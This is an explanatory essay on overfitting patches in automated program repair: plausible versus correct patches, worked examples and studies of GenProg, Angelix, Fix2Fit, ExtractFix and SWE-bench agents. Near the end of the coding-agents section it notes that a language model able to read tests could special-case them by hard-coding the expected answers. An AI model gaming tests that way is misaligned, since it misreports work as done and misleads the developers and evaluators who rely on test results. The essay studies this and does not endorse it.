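# Abhik Roychoudhury on overfitting patches and weak tests in automated program repair

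## What an overfitting patch is

Abhik Roychoudhury is a computer scientist who works on automated program repair at the National University of Singapore, where he has led a research group since 2001. A repair tool takes a buggy program and a criterion of correctness, and searches for a patch, a change to the code that makes the program meet the criterion. In 2013 he published SemFix, an early repair tool, with Hoang Nguyen, Dawei Qi and Satish Chandra. NUS Computing's *Prof Abhik Roychoudhury Inducted into Inaugural Class* counts SemFix among the work that helped make program repair a field of its own. AutoCodeRover, a later tool from his group, uses a language model to search a code base and write the patch. The software company SonarSource acquired it in 2025.

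Roychoudhury sets out his view of the field in three texts. *Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury, 2019) introduces the subject to general readers of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. The survey *Program Repair* (Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury, 2022) covers the same subject at much greater length and includes a chapter on overfitting. *Agentic AI Software Engineer* (Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a short opinion article, discusses code written by language models and names trust as the main obstacle to its use. The first two texts contain the definitions and worked examples.

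### Plausible, correct and overfitting

Le Goues and colleagues define the repair problem as finding a small modification of a program P that passes every test in a test suite T, where P fails at least one of those tests. A test suite is a set of inputs, each with the output the program should give. The failing tests show that there is a bug, and the passing tests check behaviour that the patch should not change. "Small" has no exact meaning here, but reflects developers' preference for simple patches. Some tools look for the smallest possible patch, while others accept larger patches in exchange for speed.

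This definition leaves out the program's purpose. A tool that solves the problem as stated has found a *plausible* patch, one that passes every test in the given suite. A *correct* patch makes the program do what its developers intended on all inputs, including those that nobody tested. An *overfitting* patch is plausible but not correct. Gao and colleagues draw these as nested sets, with the correct patches inside the plausible ones and the plausible ones inside a large space of candidates. The plausible set rarely contains only correct patches. A tool can check whether a candidate is plausible by running the tests, but it has no comparable way to check whether a plausible patch is correct.

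A patch is correct if it behaves correctly, even if it looks different from the one a person would write. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, came from a missing length check. The developers' patch stops if 1 + 2 + payload + 16 is greater than the length of the record. Le Goues and colleagues reproduce a repair tool's patch that continues only if payload + 18 is less than that length. The two checks are equivalent because the lengths are whole numbers.

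They call weak specifications the "grand challenge" of the field. A specification states what a program should do, and few programs have a detailed formal one. Software can be proved correct against such a specification, but the pace and scale of modern development make this impractical for nearly everything except safety-critical systems. Repair tools therefore rely on tests, and a test suite is an incomplete specification. Better engineering does not remove this difficulty, because a faster tool that can make more kinds of edits will still accept a patch on the basis that it passes the tests.

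In *Automatic Program Repair* (2021), a magazine introduction, Le Goues, Pradel, Roychoudhury and colleagues wrote that an overfitting patch treats the symptom that a failing test revealed but leaves the underlying error in place. Telling the symptom from the error automatically, they wrote, "is an unsolved problem". They also pointed out that the definition of a bug often exists only in the programmer's mind, and that human programmers commit incomplete fixes too.

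### Three ways to produce a patch

Most tools begin by ranking places in the code by how likely they are to contain the bug. Search-based tools then make many edits at those places, often by deleting lines or copying them from elsewhere in the program, and run the tests on each result. GenProg, a well-known early example, keeps the variants that pass more tests, then recombines and mutates them. Constraint-based tools such as SemFix use the tests to derive a logical formula for what the replacement code must do, then build code that satisfies it. Learning-based tools train on existing code and programmers' past patches. Some then rank candidate patches, and others predict the repaired code.

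A model that predicts the repaired code directly needs no test suite to produce it. But Gao and colleagues note that developers can check its output with a compiler and the available tests, like any other candidate patch, and the gaps in the tests then matter again.

### The triangle program

The running example in the 2019 article is a function that takes three side lengths, a, b and c, and classifies the triangle. In outline, with `==` for "equals" and `!=` for "does not equal":

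```
any side zero or negative    ->  INVALID
otherwise, a == b and b == c ->  EQUILATERAL
otherwise, a == b or b != c  ->  ISOSCELES   (faulty condition)
otherwise                    ->  SCALENE
```

An isosceles triangle has two equal sides, so the faulty condition should be `a == b or b == c or a == c`. As it stands it is badly off. If all three sides differ, then `b != c` is true, and the program returns ISOSCELES for every scalene triangle there is. The suite has six tests:

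| Sides (a, b, c) | Right answer | Buggy program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, −1) | INVALID | INVALID |
| (1, 1, 1) | EQUILATERAL | EQUILATERAL |
| (2, 2, 3) | ISOSCELES | ISOSCELES |
| (3, 2, 2) | ISOSCELES | SCALENE |
| (2, 3, 2) | ISOSCELES | ISOSCELES |
| (2, 3, 4) | SCALENE | ISOSCELES |

The code fails two of the six tests. Roychoudhury's (2026) slides in *Agentic AI for Software* reuse the example and mark the same two failures, under a heading that puts "intent" in quotation marks because the tests stand in for it. The code passes one of the other four tests, (2, 3, 2), by luck. It gives the right answer because the second and third sides differ, when it should do so because the first and third are equal.

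That lucky test is still useful because it rules out the obvious repair, a one-character change from `!=` to `==` that gives `a == b or b == c`. This patch fixes both failures, but the program then returns SCALENE for (2, 3, 2), so the suite rejects it. Without that test, the patch would have been plausible but wrong. The right repair has to add a comparison, `a == c`, that occurs nowhere in the program. Le Goues and colleagues note that a search-based tool that copies existing code would struggle to find it for that reason.

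They also give a deliberately extreme example of a patch that would pass. It returns INVALID if the sides are −1, −1 and −1, EQUILATERAL if they are 1, 1 and 1, ISOSCELES if they are 2, 2 and 3, and so on through the suite. This patch is just a table of the test answers, useless for any other triangle. Citing a 2015 study by Edward Smith and colleagues, they write that overfitting patches more commonly disable or delete functionality that the suite barely tests. If no test uses a feature, a patch can remove it and still pass.

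A preference for small patches gets rid of the lookup table. It gives much less protection against patches that resemble an honest repair, as the constraint-based route shows. SemFix replaces the faulty condition with an unknown function f(a, b, c) that returns true or false. It then runs each test symbolically, which means that it carries formulas through the program where an ordinary run would carry numbers. Each test t yields a constraint of the form

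ψₜ ≡ πₜ ∧ (output = expected)

where πₜ is the condition under which the program follows the path that test t takes, and ∧ means "and". The first two tests return before they reach the faulty condition, so nothing about f follows from them. In the other four the program returns ISOSCELES if f is true and SCALENE if it is false. Each expected answer therefore fixes one value of f. Joined together, they require f to be true for (2, 2, 3), (3, 2, 2) and (2, 3, 2), and false for (2, 3, 4). Any condition that meets this constraint passes all six tests.

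Le Goues and colleagues then write that if f may contain only relational operators, "most search or solving techniques will find" the right condition. This is too optimistic, because relational operators, which compare two values, include `>=` ("is at least"). A counterexample, not in the article, is the condition `a >= b or b >= c`. Its first half is true for (2, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 2), its second half is true for (2, 3, 2), and both halves are false for (2, 3, 4), so it meets the constraint. It also has two comparisons where the right condition has three, so a tool that looks for the smallest patch may choose it instead. Yet the patched program returns ISOSCELES for (4, 3, 2). It returns SCALENE only if the sides are in strictly rising order, so it gets the other five orderings of any scalene triangle wrong.

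The natural response is to add (4, 3, 2) to the suite with the answer SCALENE. That rules out this patch, but `(a >= b and c >= b) or a == c` passes all seven tests. This condition is true whenever b is no longer than either of the other two sides, so the program classifies (3, 2, 4) as isosceles. It is also false for (3, 3, 2), an isosceles triangle that the original, buggy program classified correctly. Gao and colleagues write that an overfitting patch may fix a bug partially or introduce new errors. The shorter condition is a partial fix that breaks nothing, while the longer one introduces a new error.

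Whether a test suite is weak depends partly on what conditions the repair tool can write. The article's claim holds on a narrower reading, in which f may compare the sides using only `==` and `!=`. Three sides that reach the faulty condition then fall into one of four cases: a equals b, b equals c, a equals c, or no two are equal. The suite has exactly one test for each case, so any such condition that passes is correct on every input. If f may also use `>=`, the order of the sides matters too, and the original suite covers only four of the twelve possible cases. If f may also use fixed numbers, as the lookup table does, the suite would have to test every possible input.

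Even with the right condition, the repaired program returns SCALENE for lengths of 1, 2 and 9, which cannot form a triangle. Whether this is a bug depends on what the function's author wanted, and no test in the suite covers this case.

### The string copy

Gao and colleagues illustrate overfitting with a function that copies n characters from one array, src, to another, dest, and returns the number copied. A counter starts at −1. Each time through the loop, the function adds one to the counter and, if the result is below n, copies the character at that position. Otherwise, the loop ends and the function returns the counter. The function never checks the arrays' lengths, so if n is greater than the length of either, it runs past the end of that array, an error called a buffer overflow.

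The program has three tests. The first copies SOF into COM with n = 3, and the second copies DHT into APP0 with n = 3. Both return 3, as they should. The third copies APP0 into DQT with n = 4. It should also return 3, because there is room for only three characters, but the program crashes.

The patch in the survey adds a second check to the loop, so the counter must be below 3 as well as below n. In the failing test, the function now copies A, P and P at positions 0, 1 and 2. At position 3 the first check holds, since 3 is below 4, but the second fails, so the function returns 3. The other two tests stop at the same place as before, and all three tests pass.

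The number 3 comes from the tests and has no other connection with the bug. The tests are weaker than the survey suggests. All three expect the answer 3 and check only the returned number, so a function that copied nothing and returned 3 would also pass.

Gao and colleagues use the arrays APP0 and COM1 with n = 5 to show that the patched program is still wrong, and write that these still trigger the overflow. The program is still wrong, but this example does not cause an overflow. Traced by hand, the printed code copies three characters and stops at position 3, because 3 is not below 3. It returns 3 when it should return 4, since both arrays have room for four characters, and dest ends up holding APP1, three new characters and one old one. With n = 4, the patch introduces an error, because the unpatched program correctly copies all four characters and returns 4, while the patched one again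 stops at three.

The patch leaves the original overflow in place for short arrays. If the arrays hold two characters each and n is 3, the counter reaches 2, both checks hold, and the function writes past the end of dest. The patch also adds a new bug for long arrays, which may be harder to notice because a wrong count does not crash anything by itself.

A correct patch would stop copying at the end of the shorter array. The third test fits that rule, but it fits "never copy more than three characters" equally well, and the tool had no other information.

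### Overfitting to other criteria

Tests are the usual criterion for repair, but Gao and colleagues argue that a patch can overfit to other criteria too.

One alternative is a constraint that must hold over a whole range of inputs. For a sorting function, it might be that each element of the output is no larger than the next. This constraint covers every possible input, which no practical test suite does. It is still incomplete, because a function that overwrites the whole list with zeros also satisfies it. For many bugs, nobody has written a constraint. SemFix and its successor Angelix derive theirs from the tests, so the gaps in the tests carry over, as they did with the triangles. Other tools use general constraints, such as that the program must not crash or must not use memory after releasing it. A patch that meets these constraints frees the program of crashes, or of one type of vulnerability,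 but the program may still compute the wrong result.

A static analyser, a tool that looks for bugs in source code without running it, can also supply the criterion. The patch then has to make the analyser's warning go away. The survey's example is a memory leak that Infer, Facebook's analyser, detected in a C program. A function requests a block of memory for a table, then a second block for the table's first node. If the second request fails, the function returns without releasing the first block. The correct fix adds one line that releases it before returning. But the analyser's rule is only that the program must free whatever it has allocated, so a patch that deletes the first request also removes the warning, even though it leaves the table without the memory it needs.

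## How often patches that pass the tests are wrong

In most evaluations of test-driven repair tools before 2015, researchers judged patches by the same tests the tools used to find them, so overfitting patches counted as successes. Measuring overfitting requires a second standard of correctness, and the reported rates depend heavily on which one researchers choose.

### Search-based tools

Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students had written for an introductory course at the University of California, Davis. The instructor's own solutions are 13 to 24 lines long. Each program has two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment text, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the other, which exercises every branch of a reference solution. In the main experiment, the repair tools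 worked with the instructor's suite. The other suite served as held-out tests, which researchers keep back while a tool produces a patch and then use to judge it.

The two tools were GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, which tries single edits at random. Given all or part of the instructor's suite, each found a plausible patch for nearly 60% of the 778 programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. The median patch from either tool passed 75% of the held-out tests. This implies that at least half the patches overfitted, since a patch overfits if it fails even one held-out test. If a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them.

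One of the assignments was to return the median of three numbers. A student's version was close, passing six of the instructor's seven tests and five of the six KLEE tests. The researchers swapped the suites and gave GenProg the KLEE tests. One of its patches makes the program return the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one KLEE test, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than the first, and its third number is the median, so the patch passes all six. On the instructor's tests, the patched program returns 8 for (6, 2, 8) and 2 for (8, 6, 2), when the answer is 6 both times. It passes five of those seven tests, one fewer than the student's buggy version. The KLEE suite was too weak to guide this repair, even though it covers every branch of a correct solution.

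GenProg trims each patch down to the edits it needs. Smith and colleagues compared trimmed patches with untrimmed ones and found no significant difference in overfitting.

The students had fixed the same bugs under similar conditions. They learned how many of the instructor's tests their code passed, but never saw the tests. Their fixes also overfitted. The median student fix did slightly better on the held-out tests than the median patch from either tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students were beginners writing twenty-line programs, so their results are weak evidence about professional developers.

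In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined patches that earlier papers had reported as successes on large, real programs. The patches came from GenProg, its relative AE, and RSRepair, also known as TrpAutoRepair. They counted a patch as wrong if the defect was still there, and for every wrong patch they had a test that exposed the defect.

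| Tool | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

Two faults explain these numbers. Some test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which usually signals success, and ignored its output. Many "repaired" programs therefore gave wrong answers on tests they had supposedly passed. This fault explains 37 of GenProg's 53 incorrect repairs. The patches for the other 16 did pass the tests but overfitted to them.

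Most of the plausible patches only removed functionality. Of GenProg's 110, 104 had the same effect as deleting a piece of code or inserting a single early return or exit. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, which was as good as AE and better than the other two tools. Some of the original patches deleted security checks and introduced new buffer overflows.

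They also corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on those defects. It found no patches, correct or incorrect. A later tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could generate only three of those patches.

### Constraint-based tools

Roychoudhury's own tools, SemFix and Angelix, are constraint-based. In *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (2018), Le, Thung and colleagues tested whether constraint-based repair avoids overfitting. Le Goues, who helped create GenProg, co-wrote both this study and the one by Smith.

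They reused the student programs whose outputs the tools could handle, and again held out the KLEE tests. Of Angelix's 81 patches, 61 (75%) failed at least one held-out test. For SemFix, the counts in the paper's table add up to 86 of 99 (87%), though its text gives 90%. They also used simple bugs from Codeforces, a programming contest with one test suite for contestants and another that only the judges see. On these bugs, 44 of Angelix's 81 patches (54%) and 38 of SemFix's 56 (68%) overfitted.

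These rates cannot be compared with the 75% that Smith and colleagues reported, which is a share of tests passed. They also come from small programs, because large ones rarely have two thorough test suites. For larger software, Le and colleagues used nine bugs from real Java programs. For each bug, at least one of three versions of the tool produced a patch equivalent to the developers' own. This result is encouraging, but they had picked bugs whose human fixes were short and easy to understand.

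Using more tests did not reliably reduce overfitting. Angelix normally starts with two tests and adds others as needed. When the researchers made it use every available test from the start, overfitting fell from 75% to 70% on the student programs. On the contest programs, it rose from 54% to 81%, while the number of patches rose from 81 to 126. The researchers suspect that the contestants' test suites, which average three tests compared with about 40 for the judges' suites, are so weak that wrong code can easily pass them.

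Angelix also produced the Heartbleed patch in the 2019 article, and there it fixed an important bug correctly. Its check matches the developers' because payload + 18 < L and payload + 19 ≤ L, where L is the length of the record, are the same condition for whole numbers. The developers' check comes first and discards any record that is too short, while the tool's applies only to requests, where the dangerous copying happens. Le Goues and colleagues call the patches functionally equivalent, which is fair with respect to the leak. But this is a single case that they selected, so it is weak evidence of how often repair works.

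### Rinard's letter

In April 2020, the same magazine published a letter from Martin Rinard, *Adding More Color to Patch Picture*, that criticised the 2019 article's selection of evidence. Rinard (2020) wrote that the article highlighted GenProg, SemFix and Angelix, which its first and third authors had helped to develop, but left out the numbers that would show what such systems can do. Rinard had co-authored the re-examination by Qi and colleagues, and most of his letter restates its finding that GenProg, once the test scripts are corrected, fixes two of the 105 supposed bugs rather than 55. He added that 36 of the 105 were never bugs, because the developers had changed the program's behaviour on purpose.

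His charge of misreporting was about websites that GenProg's authors maintained. He wrote that these sites still did not reflect corrections the authors had known about since autumn 2014. He did not say that the article misstated any figure. The magazine printed no reply from Le Goues, Pradel or Roychoudhury with the letter.

For comparison, Rinard gave results for Prophet, a tool from his own group that he called the state of the art on this benchmark. It produced correct patches for 18 of the 69 real bugs. For another 21, it produced patches that passed the tests, but all of them were wrong. So even the better tool produced a correct patch for slightly fewer than half of the bugs where it found one that passed the tests. Rinard thought this might explain why commercial repair tools concentrate on narrow classes of bug, such as null dereferences.

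The letter's complaint about missing numbers is fair. The article warned readers about overfitting but didn't say how rarely GenProg's patches had been correct. The letter, however, gives no figures for SemFix or Angelix. Le and colleagues had published such figures two years earlier, and those were also unfavorable.

### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a code search or a test runner, and chooses its own steps. The best-known benchmark for such agents has been SWE-bench, released in 2023. Each task comes from an issue that developers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and its patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests for that fix. SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened.

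An agent on SWE-bench never sees the grading tests, so they are in effect held-out tests. GenProg's wrong patches came from a search that stopped as soon as the tests passed. The agent can't search against the grading tests in this way, but they may still fail to catch a wrong patch.

*SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined the patches that an early agent running GPT-4 had produced for SWE-bench Verified. Of those that passed the tests, 12.5% were incorrect and another 9.8% were incomplete. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), by Wang, Pradel and Liu, is a fuller study. Pradel is one of Roychoudhury's co-authors on the 2019 article. The study checked 877 plausible patches from three leading agents against several standards in turn.

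The mildest check was to run all of the project's tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers changed in the original fix. With the rest included, 7.8% of the plausible patches failed. These patches caused regressions that existing tests would have caught.

Next, the researchers compared each patch with the human fix. Their tool, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It found such a test for 29.6% of the plausible patches. A patch that behaves differently from the human fix is not necessarily wrong, because the two may differ only on inputs that nobody should supply. So the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. They then estimated that about 11% of all plausible patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by 6.2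 percentage points according to the abstract, or 6.4 according to the introduction.

The 51 undecided cases matter more than that small discrepancy, because if all of them were wrong, the share of wrong patches would be close to 30%. Wang and colleagues note that issue statements in the benchmark are often too vague. When a request is vague, there is no firm standard for calling a patch wrong.

One of their clear cases is a kind of wrong patch that was already known in 2015. SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, gave an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with automatic evaluation switched off, even though the coordinates were ordinary whole numbers. The developers corrected the faulty check, but the agent's patch skips it whenever automatic evaluation is off. This removes the error, but the library now also accepts points that really do have imaginary coordinates.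 The patch passed because none of the grading tests included such a point.

Deletion is no longer the dominant pattern. In the sample of 77, the most common reason the behaviour differed, with 36 cases, was that both patches made the same change in slightly different ways. The agent had changed something extra in 21 cases and left out a change in only 4. Of the 22 patches that were certainly wrong, half solved the reported issue but broke something else.

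A project may also refuse a patch that computes the right thing. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches.

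METR divides each acceptance rate by that baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches, and the models scored on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

Half is too high an estimate of overfitting because many of the maintainers' objections concerned code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions. Only some were that the patch did not fix the issue or that it broke other code. GPT-5 was notably weak on quality. The conditions were also artificial. The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to a review, and the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. METR does not read the result as a fixed limit on what agents can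 do, and newer models may do better than the ones it tested. Its evidence that the gap was widening is weak, and disappears if the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out.

### Tests that reject correct patches

In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) mainly describes correct patches that fail the tests, rather than wrong patches that pass. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for one issue import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue text never mentions, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails. In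 another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned.

These percentages apply to tasks that had already given a strong model trouble. They amount to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks. Because the audit started from failures, it provides little evidence about wrong patches that pass. Its results also seem to conflict with METR's on the same benchmark. When METR's maintainers looked at a few patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. The samples differ, and METR's covers only three projects, so both findings could be true.

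A test suite can easily be too strict and too weak at once. Developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm the change they have just made, so the tests may depend on the names and structure of that change but not check nearby behaviour that a different patch might break. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and later found overly strict tests there too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* similarly explains that tests written for a pull request validate a specific change and do not set a standard for every possible solution.

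OpenAI's other reason was contamination. The projects and their fixes are public, and for at least some tasks, every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description word for word. A remembered fix may be correct, so this is a different problem from accepting a wrong patch, but it still makes the score overstate the model's skill.

These figures also leave out one form of overfitting, because the tests are hidden from the model. A model that can read the tests can special-case them by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, which would be a lookup table like the hard-coded triangle patch. GenProg could hardly have written that table, because it only deleted and rearranged code already in the program, but a language model can write any code. SWE-bench scores don't measure how often agents special-case tests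 they can read in an ordinary code base.

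## Ways to catch overfitting patches, and their limits

A test suite cannot separate correct patches from overfitting ones, so any remedy must use information from outside the suite. Gao and colleagues devote a chapter of their survey to such remedies. They range from general assumptions about what good patches look like, which take almost no effort to apply, to direct answers from the developer.

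### Small changes and forbidden edits

The simplest approach is to assume the program is nearly right and prefer the patch that changes it least. A tool can measure the change in the code's text or in its behaviour. Suppose the faulty condition is `a < 10` and two replacements pass the tests. The condition `a <= 13` gives a different result from the original for four integers, 10 to 13, while `a <= 15` does so for six. The tool therefore prefers `a <= 13`. If the developer meant `a <= 15`, the tool is wrong and cannot detect the error from the count.

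Measuring how much a patch changes the program's text has the same weakness. In another of the survey's examples, a function adds 1 to y if x > y, subtracts 1 otherwise, and returns the result plus 2. When x and y are both 0, it returns 1 but should return 3. The correct patch changes `>` to `>=`. Changing the subtraction to an addition also gives 3 and is just as small an edit, but the function would then always add 1 to y.

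A tool can also refuse certain edits outright. *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016), which Roychoudhury co-wrote, proposes a list of edits that a search-based tool may not make even if the result passes every test. One rule forbids deleting a return statement, an exit call or an assertion. The survey illustrates this rule with a function that reports that a file is not in the PPM image format, then exits with an error code. Deleting the exit only hides the error, and the program carries on with the bad file. Other rules forbid deleting an if-statement or inserting an early return in the middle of a block.

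In *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools*, adding anti-pattern rules to one tool cut its plausible patches from 67 to 29 across 14 bugs. The rules suit tools like GenProg, whose wrong patches were mostly deletions. They would probably catch fewer wrong patches from coding agents, which more often make extra changes. They can also block a correct patch, because removing code is sometimes the right fix. Kali, which can only remove functionality, fixed three defects correctly.

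Learning-based tools can rank candidate patches by features such as the kind of edit and how the patch uses variables. The past fixes they learn from provide information about programs in general, but not about what this particular program should do.

### New tests and the oracle problem

More tests would rule out more wrong patches, and software can generate many test inputs. A useful input has to reach the patched line and make the candidate patches behave differently. Ordinary generators are of little use here because they are designed to reach as much code as possible.

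The survey's example is a Java function that converts a word to true or false. For a three-letter string, it checks for "yes" and should otherwise return false, but the final return statement is missing, so execution continues into the code for four-letter strings. Given "tru", that code matches the t, r and u, then crashes when it looks for a fourth letter.

The repair tool NoPol replaced the check that the first letter is Y with a check that the string exists, which is always true at that point. The function now correctly returns false for "tru", but it returns true for any three-character string that ends in "es". A test generator can find such an input if it is directed to a dummy branch that runs only when the old and new conditions disagree. For example, it can produce "@es", for which the patched function wrongly returns true.

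With many candidate patches, it is more efficient to look for inputs that split them into groups. The survey lists four wrong patches, whose conditions are that the first letter is not W, X, Y and Z respectively. All four conditions are true for "tru", so the patches start in one group. The input "Wru" splits the group because it makes only the first condition false. The generator keeps inputs that split a group and mutates them further, here into "Xru", "Yru" and "Zru".

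Gao and colleagues also say that the tool can discard the first patch because it still crashes on "Wru", but it does not crash in the code they print. Execution continues into the code for four-letter strings, which looks for a fourth letter only if the first is t or T, so the function correctly returns false. None of the four patches can crash on a three-letter string. All four are wrong, since each returns true for "@es" and the third also returns false for "Yes", but only someone who knows the right answers can tell.

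This is the oracle problem. An oracle is whatever tells us the right output for a given input. In *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out that software can generate inputs but generally not oracles. A tool could ask a developer only about inputs on which the programs disagree, but that may still be a lot of questions.

Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury (2019) introduced Fix2Fit in *Crash-Avoiding Program Repair*. Its oracle checks only that the program does not crash, so it needs no human help. Fix2Fit adds sanitizers, which turn hidden faults such as buffer overflows into crashes. It generates inputs with a fuzzer, a program that mutates inputs at random and keeps the promising ones, and it prioritizes inputs that split groups of patches.

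A bug in the video library FFmpeg shows what this oracle can and cannot detect. To decode an image, the program needs at least width + 4 free bytes in a buffer, but it stops with an error only if fewer than width + 3 remain. With exactly width + 3, it writes past the end. Fix2Fit starts with 1,807 plausible patches for this bug. One makes the program stop if more than width + 2 bytes remain. That handles the failing test, but the program overflows when exactly width + 2 remain, and a generated test exposes this. Another patch makes the program stop if fewer than width + 6 remain. This version is safe, but it rejects valid images that leave width + 4 or width + 5 bytes. The oracle cannot detect this error because rejecting an image doesn't cause a crash.

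On 81 defects in six open-source projects, Fix2Fit discarded between 28% and 95% of each project's plausible patches in 24 hours. For FFmpeg it discarded 61%, compared with 52% for AFL, a standard fuzzer that ignores the patches. Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury give no formal guarantee, because a fuzzer never tries every input. When they ran the surviving patches on tests from two other fuzzers, 3.7% still crashed.

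They also estimated that knowing the right output for 5 to 10 of the generated tests would raise the reduction to 93%. No developer supplied those outputs, and the estimate assumes that whenever a test splits a group of patches, only one of the resulting subgroups is right. *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) describes a method that alternates between fuzzing patches and fuzzing inputs. It was more effective than Fix2Fit on a benchmark of security bugs.

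Xiong and colleagues tried to detect non-crashing errors without an oracle. They assume that a correct patch barely changes how the passing tests run, but clearly changes how the failing tests run. One incorrect patch in their data makes a chart-drawing function return immediately. The tests all pass because they check only that drawing raises no exception. But a test that used to run the whole drawing routine now skips it, and the method uses this change to identify the patch as incorrect. The method guesses whether a new input should pass or fail based on existing tests that execute similarly. On 139 patches, it filtered out 56.3% of the incorrect ones and none of the correct ones. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this does not solve the oracle problem, because the new tests the method labels as failing are unlikely to expose new faults.

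### From one crash to a constraint

A fuzzer may miss an input that still crashes the patched program. ExtractFix, which Gao, Wang and colleagues (2020) presented in *Beyond Tests*, aims to rule out all such inputs. It takes a single crashing input, works out the general condition that the crash violated, and looks for a patch that makes this condition hold on every input.

Their example comes from Coreutils, a set of standard command-line tools. A function fills a buffer `r` of `size` bytes with a repeating pattern. It writes the first three bytes, then keeps copying what it has written so far, which doubles the filled length `i` each time. A final copy fills the rest.

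```
for (i = 3; i < size / 2; i *= 2)
    memcpy(r + i, r, i);
if (i < size)
    memcpy(r + i, r, size - i);    // crashes here
```

The call `memcpy(p, q, s)` copies s bytes from q to p, and the two regions must not overlap. In the failing test, size is 13. Division rounds down, so size/2 is 6 and the loop stops when i reaches 6. The final copy takes the bytes at positions 0 to 6 and writes them to positions 6 to 12. Position 6 is in both regions, so a sanitizer stops the program.

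ExtractFix has a template for this error, which requires that p + s ≤ q or q + s ≤ p. Filling in the values from the crashing line gives

r + size ≤ r  or  r + size − i ≤ r + i

The first half is impossible unless the buffer is empty, and the second simplifies to size ≤ 2i, which is the crash-free constraint. The tool works backwards from the crash to find what must hold at the loop condition, then searches for a new condition that satisfies the constraint for every size. It finds `i <= size / 2`, which matches the developers' fix. (The survey misprints this once as `i < size/2`, the original faulty condition.) The loop now ends only when i is greater than size/2 rounded down, so 2i always exceeds size.

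Fix2Fit's patch for the same bug was `i < size / 2 || i == 6`, where `||` means "or". It passes the failing test and overfits:

| Size | Original | Fix2Fit's patch | ExtractFix's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | regions overlap | regions overlap | works |
| 8 | works | writes 12 bytes | works |
| 13 | regions overlap | works | works |
| 25 | regions overlap | regions overlap | works |

Gao, Wang and colleagues mention the failure at size 7. The other rows come from tracing the loop by hand. The original program fails at 7, 13, 25, 49 and so on, and Fix2Fit's patch fixes only the failure at 13. The patch also introduces an error for sizes 8 to 11, where the program writes past the end of the space it is meant to fill.

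Choosing the patch that changes behaviour least would have meant choosing the wrong one here. Fix2Fit's condition gives a different result from the original for only 14 combinations of i and size, all with i equal to 6. The correct condition gives a different result from the original for two sizes at every value of i.

According to the survey, such a patch is guaranteed to remove the crash completely. That holds if the tool's analysis covers every path between the patch and the crash, but Gao, Wang and colleagues concede that it can miss some, for example inside loops. Even a complete guarantee would cover only this crash. The image library LibTIFF, for example, had a flaw in which shifting a number by 63 or more bits made the result overflow. ExtractFix's patch rejects shifts of 63 or more bits, but the developers' patch rejects any above 16, so the two patched programs behave differently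 for shifts of 17 to 62 bits. ExtractFix could not have derived the limit of 16 from a constraint about overflow.

ExtractFix produced 43 patches for 56 vulnerabilities. The researchers compared these by hand with the developers' patches and judged 28 equivalent. Fix2Fit produced 33 patches, of which 11 were correct, and Angelix produced 21, of which 5 were correct, although neither tool could run on every program. About a third of ExtractFix's patches were incomplete or behaved differently from the developers' fixes, even though its constraint covers all inputs.

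### A specification from the user

Concolic program repair can check properties other than crashes, because the user supplies the specification. "Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic": the tool runs the program on an actual input and records the formula for the path that this input takes. It explores inputs and patches together. A template such as `x > a`, with a between 0 and 10, stands for many patches at once, and each new path can narrow the range of a. The tool checks whether, for all x and a,

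φ(x) ∧ ψ(x, a) ∧ T(a) ⇒ σ(x)

Here φ is the condition for following the path, ψ describes the effect of the patch, T is the current range of a, and σ is the user's specification. If some x and a break this rule, the tool removes those values of a.

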